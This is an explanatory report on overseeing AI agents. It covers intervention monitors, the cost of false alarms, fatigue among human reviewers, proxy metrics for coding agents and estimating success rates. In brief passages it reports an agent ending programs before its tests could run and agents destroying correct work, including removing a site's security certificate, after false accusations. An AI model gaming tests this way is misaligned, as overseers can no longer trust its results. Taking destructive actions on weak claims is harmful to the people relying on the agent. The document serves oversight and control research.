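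Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

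Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access to code and staff that METR had at OpenAI, so they did not measure how much misconduct the monitoring misses. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

METR and Anthropic agree on the rating but differ on what supports it. If METR is right that the risk is low mostly because the models' capabilities are limited, the rating will become less secure with each more capable model unless monitoring also improves.

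## Deciding whether to intervene

Two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had a largely correct warning and let the run continue. An alarm changes nothing until somebody responds to it. The main responses differ in what they cost if the alarm is false:

| Response | What happens | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | The run continues under more frequent checks or a stronger reviewing model | Extra monitoring fees |
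| Warn the agent | The agent gets a message that something may be wrong | The agent may abandon a correct approach or "repair" correct work |
| Undo the last action | The system restores the earlier state and the agent tries again | One good step, plus any confusion that follows |
| Restart | A new attempt begins, from nothing or from saved work | The discarded work, and the new attempt may fail |
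| Ask a person | The run pauses until someone decides | The person's time, the delay, and attention that later alarms will need |
| Stop | The run ends | The whole result |

Suppose a false alarm comes at step 60 of a billing job. Restarting from scratch discards 60 good steps and, if 30% of such jobs fail, replaces a run that would have succeeded with one that has only a 70% chance of success. Undoing actions works for database changes but not for emails already sent to customers.

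Blocking a single action before it happens is often less disruptive than any of these interventions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

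### An accurate monitor that did harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a monitor acts on its own predictions. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to predict failure, using 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing and other tools. The model's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen.

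Whenever the monitor put the chance of failure above 60%, the system responded in one of two ways. It either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a message that it might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider. It could do this up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The researchers tried both responses with raw and with recalibrated probabilities, which makes four versions. The table gives each agent's success rate alone, then the range across the four versions:

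| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. On HotPotQA, even the best version for MiniMax-M2.1 lowered its success rate by about 26 points, while the best version for GLM-4.7 left that agent's success rate unchanged.

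Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen-3-8B had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the monitor intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer in 3% of its HotPotQA runs without the monitor and in 46% with it.

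The monitor's timing was barely better than chance. Qwen-3-8B got 51% of the HotPotQA questions right when the monitor timed the interventions and 49% when they came equally often but at random moments. The AUROC of 0.94 may therefore be misleading. It pools steps from only 21 test tasks, so it could largely come from telling hard tasks from easy ones.

Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even perfectly predicting which runs would fail, and intervening only in those, would have raised success on HotPotQA by just 4 to 8 points. Always picking the better of two finished runs would have raised it by 7 to 11.

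### The break-even failure rate

To find out whether an intervention helps, an overseer can run the same tasks with and without it and sort them into four groups. These are the counts for Qwen-3-8B in one round of 100 HotPotQA questions:

| | Failed with the monitor | Succeeded with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failed alone | 35 | 7 (rescued) |
| Succeeded alone | 11 (spoiled) | 47 |

Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of good runs that it spoils. Here *p* is 42%, *r* is 7/42 or 17%, and *d* is 11/58 or 19%. The change in the success rate is what the intervention rescues minus what it spoils:

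change = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In the example, that is 7 − 11 = −4 points. The intervention helps when *p* × *r* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *d*. Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *p* × (*r* + *d*) > *d*, so the condition is:

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

For these 100 questions, the break-even failure rate is 0.19/(0.17 + 0.19), or 53%. Since the agent fails on only 42% of them, the intervention does more harm than good.

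Both *r* and *d* depend on the monitor's accuracy and on how the agent reacts to being interrupted. An agent that rechecks its answer and keeps it has a low *d* even if the monitor is often wrong. Improving the agent makes intervention harder to justify, because *p* falls while the break-even rate may stay the same.

### What a 50-task pilot can tell

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* on 50 to 100 tasks before switching on any intervention. In their pilot, Qwen-3-8B attempted 50 tasks from the household game ALFWorld and failed 89% of the time (*p*). Undoing actions rescued 12% of the failing runs (*r*) and spoiled 56% of the good ones (*d*). The intervention should help because the failure rate is above the break-even rate of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

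The pilot showed a gain of 4.7 points, but this doesn't confirm the rule, because the formula only rearranges the pilot's own counts. The small difference between the predicted and observed gains comes from rounding. The real test was the full set of 202 tasks, where the agent failed more often than in the pilot, 94% of the time. With the same *r* and *d*, the gain should have been about 8 points. Intervening did help, as expected from the pilot, but by much less. Undoing actions gained 2.1 points, and the best version, a warning based on raw probabilities, gained 2.8.

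One reason is that the pilot had very few successful runs for the intervention to spoil. The percentages are consistent with 150 runs and 16 successes, nine of which the intervention spoiled. With so few successes, the true *d* could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, which would put the break-even rate between 71% and 87%. With a reliable agent, failures are scarce instead. If it fails on 5 of 50 tasks, the overseer has to estimate *r* from five runs.

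Chance also inflates both rates. An agent that solves each task half the time would show an *r* and a *d* of 50% if it ran every task twice without intervention. An overseer should therefore add a second round without the monitor to see how many runs change from failure to success on their own.

Timing rules may not carry over from one kind of task to another. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, allowing interventions only after step 5 reduced the loss caused by intervening from 6 points to 4. On ALFWorld, restricting interventions to late steps removed the gain from intervening, and the success rate with undoing fell to 4.3%, below the 5.8% the agent achieved without intervention.

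The monitor and one of the three agents in these experiments were small models, no run was longer than 15 actions, and the interventions were crude. A monitor with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one, probably because the training data came from so few tasks. The paper's totals of rescued and spoiled runs also don't match its success rates, so the rule is worth using, but not with the paper's values of *r* and *d*.

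### Advice that names the mistake

A generic warning gives the agent no information about how to fix the problem. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific approach that Meta uses with its own coding agents. A second model checks the unfinished run at regular intervals without delaying the agent. If it detects a loop, a failed tool call or a departure from the user's instructions, it sends the agent a specific instruction, such as to use the copy of a file that the agent has already read.

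After a single piece of advice, the agent recovered in 91% of 5,194 runs. In runs that needed several pieces of advice, it recovered in 79%. "Recovered" means that another model judged that the agent had stopped the specific misbehaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps. Some agents would have done this without advice, and comparisons with a control group show much smaller effects. The observer found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks when the agents received advice and in 18.6% when they did not. In a 15-day test on live traffic, advice reduced token use by 5.3% and the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2%. Nanda and colleagues don't report whether the agents completed more tasks.

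The effect was small but positive, unlike most of the results on HotPotQA and GAIA. The advice was more specific, the agents kept their work, and the tasks were different, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered. More detail doesn't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written for the situation, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

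A false warning can also ruin work that is already finished. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave agents correct work and then blamed that work for a later problem. The files contained reasons to trust the work, but the agents could not access the facts that would settle the matter. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement, removed the certificate anyway and took the site's secure connection offline.

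Across 14 recent models, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60% (MiniMax-M2.7). Mao and colleagues tested two remedies on two of the models, which had a damage rate of 42% without them. Instructing the agents to demand new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work lowered the rate to 13%. A program that held back irreversible actions until the agents cited such evidence or the user confirmed again lowered it to 12%.

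Many of these accusations came with pressure from a superior or claims of urgency, which an automated warning could leave out. All of them were false, so the experiment can't show how often the same remedies would make an agent ignore a correct alarm. Still, a warning is safer if the agent can check it. The billing agent can look up whether "the March total is 12% higher in the new database", but a warning that "this run may be failing" may lead it to change things at random.

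### When a failure does lasting harm

The break-even rule counts only successes. A stopped run never succeeds, so for stopping, *r* is 0, *d* is 1 and the break-even failure rate is 100%, which means that under this rule nobody should ever stop a run. An earlier section described one exception, where stopping frees tokens for other tasks, but in that case the monitor needed a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

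Stopping also prevents whatever damage the run would still have done. Let *V* be the value of a success, *H* the cost of the irreversible harm that a failing run would go on to cause, and *p* the chance that the flagged run is failing. Stopping avoids an average harm of *p* × *H* and gives up an average value of (1 − *p*) × *V*. It is worthwhile when:

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *H*)

If wrong invoices cost the company nine times what a finished billing job is worth, the company should stop the job once the chance of failure reaches 10%. If they cost half what the job is worth, the threshold is 67%.

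Warning the agent doesn't have the same advantage, because a good run that the warning spoils may also send wrong invoices. If a spoiled run does as much harm as any other failure, rescues and spoiled runs both count for more by the same factor, so the break-even rate remains *d*/(*r* + *d*).

It is usually better to pause the agent for a check just before an irreversible step. Suppose 30% of a company's billing jobs fail, and sending wrong invoices costs $20,000. If an engineer's check costs $50 and catches 80% of bad runs, it is worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds 50/(0.8 × 20,000), or about 0.3%. The company should therefore check the invoices every time, whether or not a monitor has raised an alarm. If the agent is instead copying data into a test database, where a failure costs $100 to repair, the same check is worthwhile only when the chance of failure exceeds 62.5%.

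Few overseers can put a figure on *H*, but they can compare jobs. Partnership on AI gives examples for its three factors:

| Factor | More control | Less control |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The agent handles sensitive personal or financial data, or can alter critical code | It schedules meetings or summarises text |
| Reversibility | It moves money, deletes records or sends messages | It works in a test environment |
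| What the agent is able to do | It chooses and combines tools freely and remembers earlier sessions | It follows a fixed workflow with set tools |

Stakes and reversibility both affect *H*, and so does how much the agent can do. An agent that can do more has more ways to fail, and its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cause other failures. The overseer can directly change how much the agent can do. If the billing agent has no permission to send email until somebody approves the invoices, an error missed at step 60 can't reach the customers.

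Irreversible steps may be rare enough for people to check them all. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified almost a million tool calls made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Claude saw each call in isolation, so it could have missed consequences that depended on the rest of the run.

### The people who answer the alarms

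Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. The share of sessions in which the agent needed no approval also rose, from about 20% for new users to more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

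Independent data suggest that users mostly correct an agent after it finishes a turn, not during it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the result after about 46%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Objecting afterwards works for code that nobody has used yet, and most turns lasted less than 90 seconds. In an eight-hour run, the first chance to object could come long after the harm.

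Requiring users to approve every action isn't a reliable alternative. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission requests and says that people stop paying close attention over time. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself mean that users are careless. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who didn't.

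People also seem to scrutinize agents' work less as they gain experience reviewing it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents on GitHub. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the code in the first half of their time in the data and 36.8% in the second half, and they wrote fewer comments. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell. The agents may have improved over those months, which would justify more approvals, and the study did not directly measure code quality.

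The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited in a longer queue. Unlike submitted code, a running agent keeps acting while it awaits review unless the alarm pauses it. If the billing agent takes one minute per step, an alarm at step 60 gives the engineer an hour before the invoices go out.

Frequent false alarms make people more likely to respond slowly or carelessly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites older research on the "cry-wolf effect", in which people respond less to an alarm after several false ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer of agents' actions who caught every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then became steadily less reliable. Sending this reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% through. This result depends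 on the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has yet measured how fast real overseers of agents do. The simulation does show that sending a person more alarms can make a system less safe, even if that person answers every one.

An overseer can test whether reviewers examine proposals carefully before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also suggests planting proposals that contain a serious mistake and are blocked from taking effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists warning signs, such as reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Its remedies include rotating reviewers between tasks and barring people from approving work they stand to benefit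 from.

Fewer, better-timed requests would also suit many users. In a survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. For the billing job, the agent could make one request just before step 120, showing the old and new monthly totals side by side.

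## Testing whether an early metric stands in for a late outcome

A company choosing between two versions of an agent has thousands of runs to compare, but the result it cares about may come months later. That result might be whether code stays easy to change, whether research holds up when others build on it, or whether a business earns money. The company therefore relies on a *proxy metric*, an early measurement such as the share of code changes that pass automated tests. A proxy metric has to predict which version will do better in the long term, whereas the progress metrics described earlier help an overseer judge a single run.

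A proxy's correlation with the outcome, which is the usual argument for using it, doesn't establish that improving the proxy will improve the outcome. Changes that pass the tests cause less trouble later than changes that fail them, but a version of the agent that passes more tests may not cause less trouble, and the company wants to know whether it will.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

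In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that certain drugs suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned each one to a drug or a placebo.

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the results for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The trial's organisers stopped both drugs early and could not explain the extra deaths.

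Extra heartbeats were correlated with death, which helped doctors identify patients at risk. But the correlation came from observing patients, so it could not show what would happen when a drug changed those heartbeats.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers call a proxy for a late outcome a *surrogate endpoint*. Some had defined it as a measure that correlates well enough with the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. In practice, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect. With *Y* for the late outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *W* for the treatment, the second condition is:

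P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

For a coding agent, *W* is the agent's version and *S* is the test result. Among changes that passed the tests, the share that turn out well must be the same for every version. The same must hold among changes that failed.

Whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Each new version of an agent is a new treatment, so a surrogate that worked for three versions may fail for the fourth.

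### A better pass rate and worse code

A treatment can make the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007).

Suppose a company assigns 2,000 software changes at random to two versions of its coding agent. Developers repair the changes that fail the tests, and the company uses all 2,000. Six months later, it counts how many are still sound, meaning that developers could build on them without a rewrite.

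| | Changes | Sound after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, passed the tests | 600 | 480 (80%) |
| Version 1, failed the tests | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| Version 1, all | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |
| Version 2, passed the tests | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Version 2, failed the tests | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Version 2, all | 1,000 | 520 (52%) |

Version 2 raises the pass rate from 60% to 80%. If a pass meant the same as it did for version 1, the company could expect 0.8 × 800 + 0.3 × 200 = 700 sound changes, an improvement of ten percentage points. The true result is eight points worse.

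*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. A better surrogate must go with a better outcome, which is true here for both versions. The treatment must improve the surrogate, which version 2 does. And at any given value of the surrogate, the treatment must not make the outcome worse. Version 2 fails this last condition because only 60% of its passing changes stay sound, compared with 80% of version 1's. It might, for example, get more tests to pass by adding special cases to functions that are already complicated, which makes the code harder for the next developer to work on in a way the tests don't measure.

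### Combining several early measures

The prediction of 700 sound changes is a simple case of a *surrogate index*, which predicts the late outcome from one or more early measures. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a prediction gives the right answer. The method combines older records, which contain the early measures and the late outcome, with a new experiment, which contains the treatments and the early measures. A model fitted to the older records predicts the late outcome for everyone in the experiment, and the estimated effect is the difference between the groups' average predictions.

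Suppose a company uses its past records to predict the share of changes that are sound, and each extra point of test pass rate adds 0.3 points to the prediction while each extra point of reviewer approval adds 0.6. A version that raises the pass rate by 20 points but lowers approval by 15 has a predicted effect of 0.3 × 20 − 0.6 × 15 = −3 points, although it would look like an improvement based on the pass rate alone.

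The method rests on three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that nothing relevant to the outcome, apart from recorded characteristics, influenced which version got which task. Random assignment ensures this. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early measures together. Adding measures makes it more plausible because they can capture more of the ways a version affects the outcome. *Comparability* means that the early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the older records and in the new experiment. In the example with two versions, surrogacy fails. If the company's older records contain only version 1's changes, comparability also fails, because a pass by version 2 is weaker evidence of a good late outcome.

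Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside had followed 5,445 welfare recipients for 36 quarters, and the programme raised their average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid Riverside's late results and tried to predict them using records of 13,725 people in three other places.

| Early data | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index |
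|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect, while the effect observed up to then was nearly twice the true one. But a statistical check rejected comparability at both six and twelve quarters. The match also depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption, without which the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. This was also a favourable case, because the first six quarters of employment are part of the 36-quarter average, whereas a passing test is not part of later maintainability in the same way.

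Online platforms have the most experience with predicting late outcomes from early metrics. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, who agreed that it is often hard to find a better proxy than the short-term version of the outcome itself, such as a week's visits as a proxy for six months' visits. They also thought that early and late effects rarely go in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

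The exceptions are more relevant to agents. Reversals tend to occur when a platform changes how it ranks content by quality. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. Code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain could take just as long to cause harm. The experts also warned that simple proxies can perform poorly after radical changes to a product, and replacing the model inside an agent may well be such a change.

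### Passing the tests and getting merged

Test pass rates are the most common proxy for coding agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares them with the judgement of the software's maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, without knowing who had written them, and decided whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

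METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose repairs maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. They rejected some repairs for poor style, but others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem.

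Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. Maintainers also reviewed 31 failed repairs, covering 27 problems, and found a valid repair for only one problem. Failure may be less informative on other benchmarks, because people had already screened this one for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests can be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution.

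METR's comparison has limits. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, several generations behind today's. Despite the overall gap, a company could still use tests to choose between versions if the gap were the same for each, but it probably isn't. GPT-5 had 61 repairs that passed, about as many as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), yet METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. If so, a pass indicates different code quality depending on the model, which violates Prentice's condition.

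Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested that condition more directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They removed the bodies of some functions from real software and had an agent write replacements. They kept only the versions that passed all the existing tests, so the agent's code and the original human code had the same early result. The agent then attempted a second task twice, once building on its own code and once on the human code.

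In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer of the second tasks when it built on its own code than when it built on human code. The largest drop was from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and 64% of the time it was the one on human code. Each agent made only one attempt per condition, so the results for single combinations are noisy, but the overall direction is fairly clear. The models may have seen the human code in training, which could explain part of the gap. It is also unknown whether human developers would have the same difficulty.

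Adding the usual measures of code quality to the index may not improve it. Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of complexity and length mostly failed to explain which code caused trouble. Differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models extend their own programs through a series of new requirements. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Telling the agents to write cleaner code lowered that share at the start but didn't slow its growth. Although this trend looks bad, given Patel and colleagues' finding, a company would still need to show that the measure predicts trouble before using it as a proxy.

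A follow-on task like Patel and colleagues' may be a better early measure, because it is a short-term version of the outcome. The company can have an agent try to extend a change the same day, instead of waiting six months to see whether developers can extend it.

### The merge decision is a proxy too

A maintainer's decision to merge a change comes sooner than long-term results, but it doesn't reliably show that the change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-examined 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

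Two other papers help compare merge decisions with what happened afterwards. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports how often projects merged each agent's changes, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports how often projects undid merged changes within 90 days.

| Agent | Changes merged | Merged changes undone, compared with human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | about half as often |
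| Cursor | 65.2% | no clear difference |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | no clear difference |
| Devin | 53.8% | about 1.3 times as often |
| Copilot | 43.0% | no clear difference |

Codex does best on both measures, but Copilot, which has the lowest merge rate, doesn't have an unusual number of reversals. Its users may have been stricter or given it harder tasks. Nobody assigned the tasks at random, so unconfoundedness doesn't hold, and five agents are too few to establish a pattern.

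Even the late outcome depends on the method used to measure it. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same Devin code can appear to last longer than human code under one method and to need changes sooner under another. The comparison also varies between projects. In one project, developers had modified 17% of the lines that agents wrote under human supervision and 93% of the lines that humans wrote. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, though the 73% is based on only 30 lines.

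### How a proxy decays under pressure

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Selection alone can cause this. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of two points, and luck in the tests adds independent variation of the same size. The version with the highest score will be about 5.3 points above average, but only about 2.6 points of that lead will reflect quality, and the rest will be luck that disappears on new work.

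Training can do more damage, because it rewards whatever raises the score, including behavior that earlier versions never showed. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from online platforms, where activity after 7 days may predict activity after 60 days in past experiments. A team can raise the 7-day figure by notifying every user on the seventh day, which brings people back briefly without making them value the product more. Athey and colleagues make the same point about clickbait. Clicks predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but not when an advertisement is designed only to attract clicks.

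Coding agents can find similar shortcuts. The OpenAI model that Baker and colleagues studied learned to end programs before their tests could run, after which passing was almost no evidence that the code worked. A benchmark score can also mislead when agents improve themselves by keeping whichever updates raise it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a score shows whether the current agent solves the sampled problems, not whether an update will help with later ones. Repeated exposure to the same test could explain a higher score.

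It is less clear how fast proxies decay in practice. METR found that models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, as one would expect if developers were increasingly training for the tests. But the difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when they were released.

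An index of several early measures is harder to raise without improving the outcome than a single measure is, though training can eventually exploit the index too. Keeping at least one measure out of training and selection is safer. For example, a company could train its agent on test results and use follow-on tasks only to compare finished versions.

### Validating a proxy and keeping it valid

Before seeing any results, the company should write down the late outcome and exactly how it will measure it. Otherwise it can choose whichever method favours the new version.

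A team can then check whether, for each past version change, the proxy would have led to the same decision as the late outcome. Cancer researchers use a similar check, called trial-level surrogacy. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that they need it because a marker can predict which patients survive even when a treatment that improves the marker does not improve survival. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) applied the idea to Netflix experiments and concluded that the benefit of running more, shorter tests outweighed the loss in reliability.

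Few companies have 200 past versions. If the proxy led to the right decision in all of eight version changes, its true error rate could still be as high as 31%, by the same calculation as for the reports from OpenAI's employees. The company can learn more by testing Prentice's condition directly on the individual changes each version made. Among the changes that passed the tests, it compares the share that stayed sound for each version. With 100 passing changes from each version in the example, the shares would differ by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12, which is enough to reveal the problem.

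Luck can make a proxy look better than it is. If one version happens to get easier tasks, its pass rate and late results will both look good, even if the version itself contributed to neither. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to split each experiment at random and measure the proxy on one half and the late outcome on the other.

The company must also keep collecting slow outcomes after it starts relying on the proxy. It can follow a random sample of changes for the full six months and keep those results out of training. It should also keep giving the old version a small random share of the work for comparison. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms tend to end bad experiments early. This leaves little evidence on whether their proxies detect harmful changes. A company that rejects a version because of its test results should therefore follow some of that version's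 work too, where that is safe.

Every change of model requires a new check. If the outcome takes six months and the company changes models every two months, the newest version with complete results will be three versions old. The company can't close that gap entirely, but it can look at results that arrive sooner, such as follow-on tasks on the first day and reversals within 30 days. Until the slower results arrive, it can limit the new version to code that would be easy to rewrite.

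## Estimating a success rate when few outcomes come back

A company that waits months for outcomes still needs to know how often its agent succeeds on this month's work. It has complete logs of the new runs but knows few of their outcomes. One way to estimate the success rate, *label-free estimation*, combines those logs with older runs whose outcomes are known. The other is to have people check a small sample of the new runs while a model judges the rest.

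### Counting the runs below a threshold

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called *average thresholded confidence*. It needs a confidence score for every run, such as the agent's final stated confidence, and a set of past runs with known outcomes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 past runs failed. The overseer sets a confidence threshold so that 200 of the past runs fall below it, the same number as failed. If 31% of this month's runs fall below that threshold, the estimated success rate is 69%.

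The runs below the threshold don't have to be the ones that failed. The past runs might divide like this:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Above the threshold | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The 80 successes below the threshold offset the 80 failures above it. The estimate for the new month is right only if those two groups are still equal in size.

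Garg and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, models that sort images or texts into fixed categories. With the better of two confidence scores, the estimate was off by less than five percentage points on average for most data sets. The error was 7 to 18 points when the new images showed subtypes missing from the training data. The situation is similar when an agent starts to receive a new kind of job.

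### Three estimates from the same logs

*Importance weighting* weights each past run by how much more or less common runs like it have become. In the example, low-confidence runs went from 20% to 31% of the total, so each gets a weight of 1.55. High-confidence runs went from 80% to 69%, so each gets a weight of 0.8625. The weighted number of successes is 80 × 1.55 + 720 × 0.8625 = 745 out of 1,000, so the estimate is 74.5%. This assumes *covariate shift*, in which the mix of runs changes but runs that look alike succeed as often as before.

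*Label shift* is the reverse assumption, that the success rate changes but successful runs still look like past successes and failed runs like past failures. In the past, 10% of the successes and 60% of the failures fell below the threshold, and 31% of all new runs do. If *s* is the new success rate, then 0.10*s* + 0.60(1 − *s*) = 0.31, which gives *s* = 58%.

| What stays the same | Estimated success rate |
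|---|---|
| The success rate at each level of confidence | 74.5% |
| The balance between successes below the threshold and failures above it | 69% |
| The confidence of successful runs and of failed runs | 58% |

All three estimates fit the logs perfectly, and only new outcomes could show which is right. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that complete knowledge of the old data and unlimited new inputs are not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. That also requires assumptions strong enough to fix how the correct answers depend on the inputs, so no single method can work for every kind of shift.

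*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which the new inputs look exactly like the old ones but the correct answers have changed. Suppose a tax rate changes on 1 July and nobody tells the billing agent. Every invoice it then produces is wrong, but no calculation on its logs could reveal this, because it does the same work with the same confidence as before.

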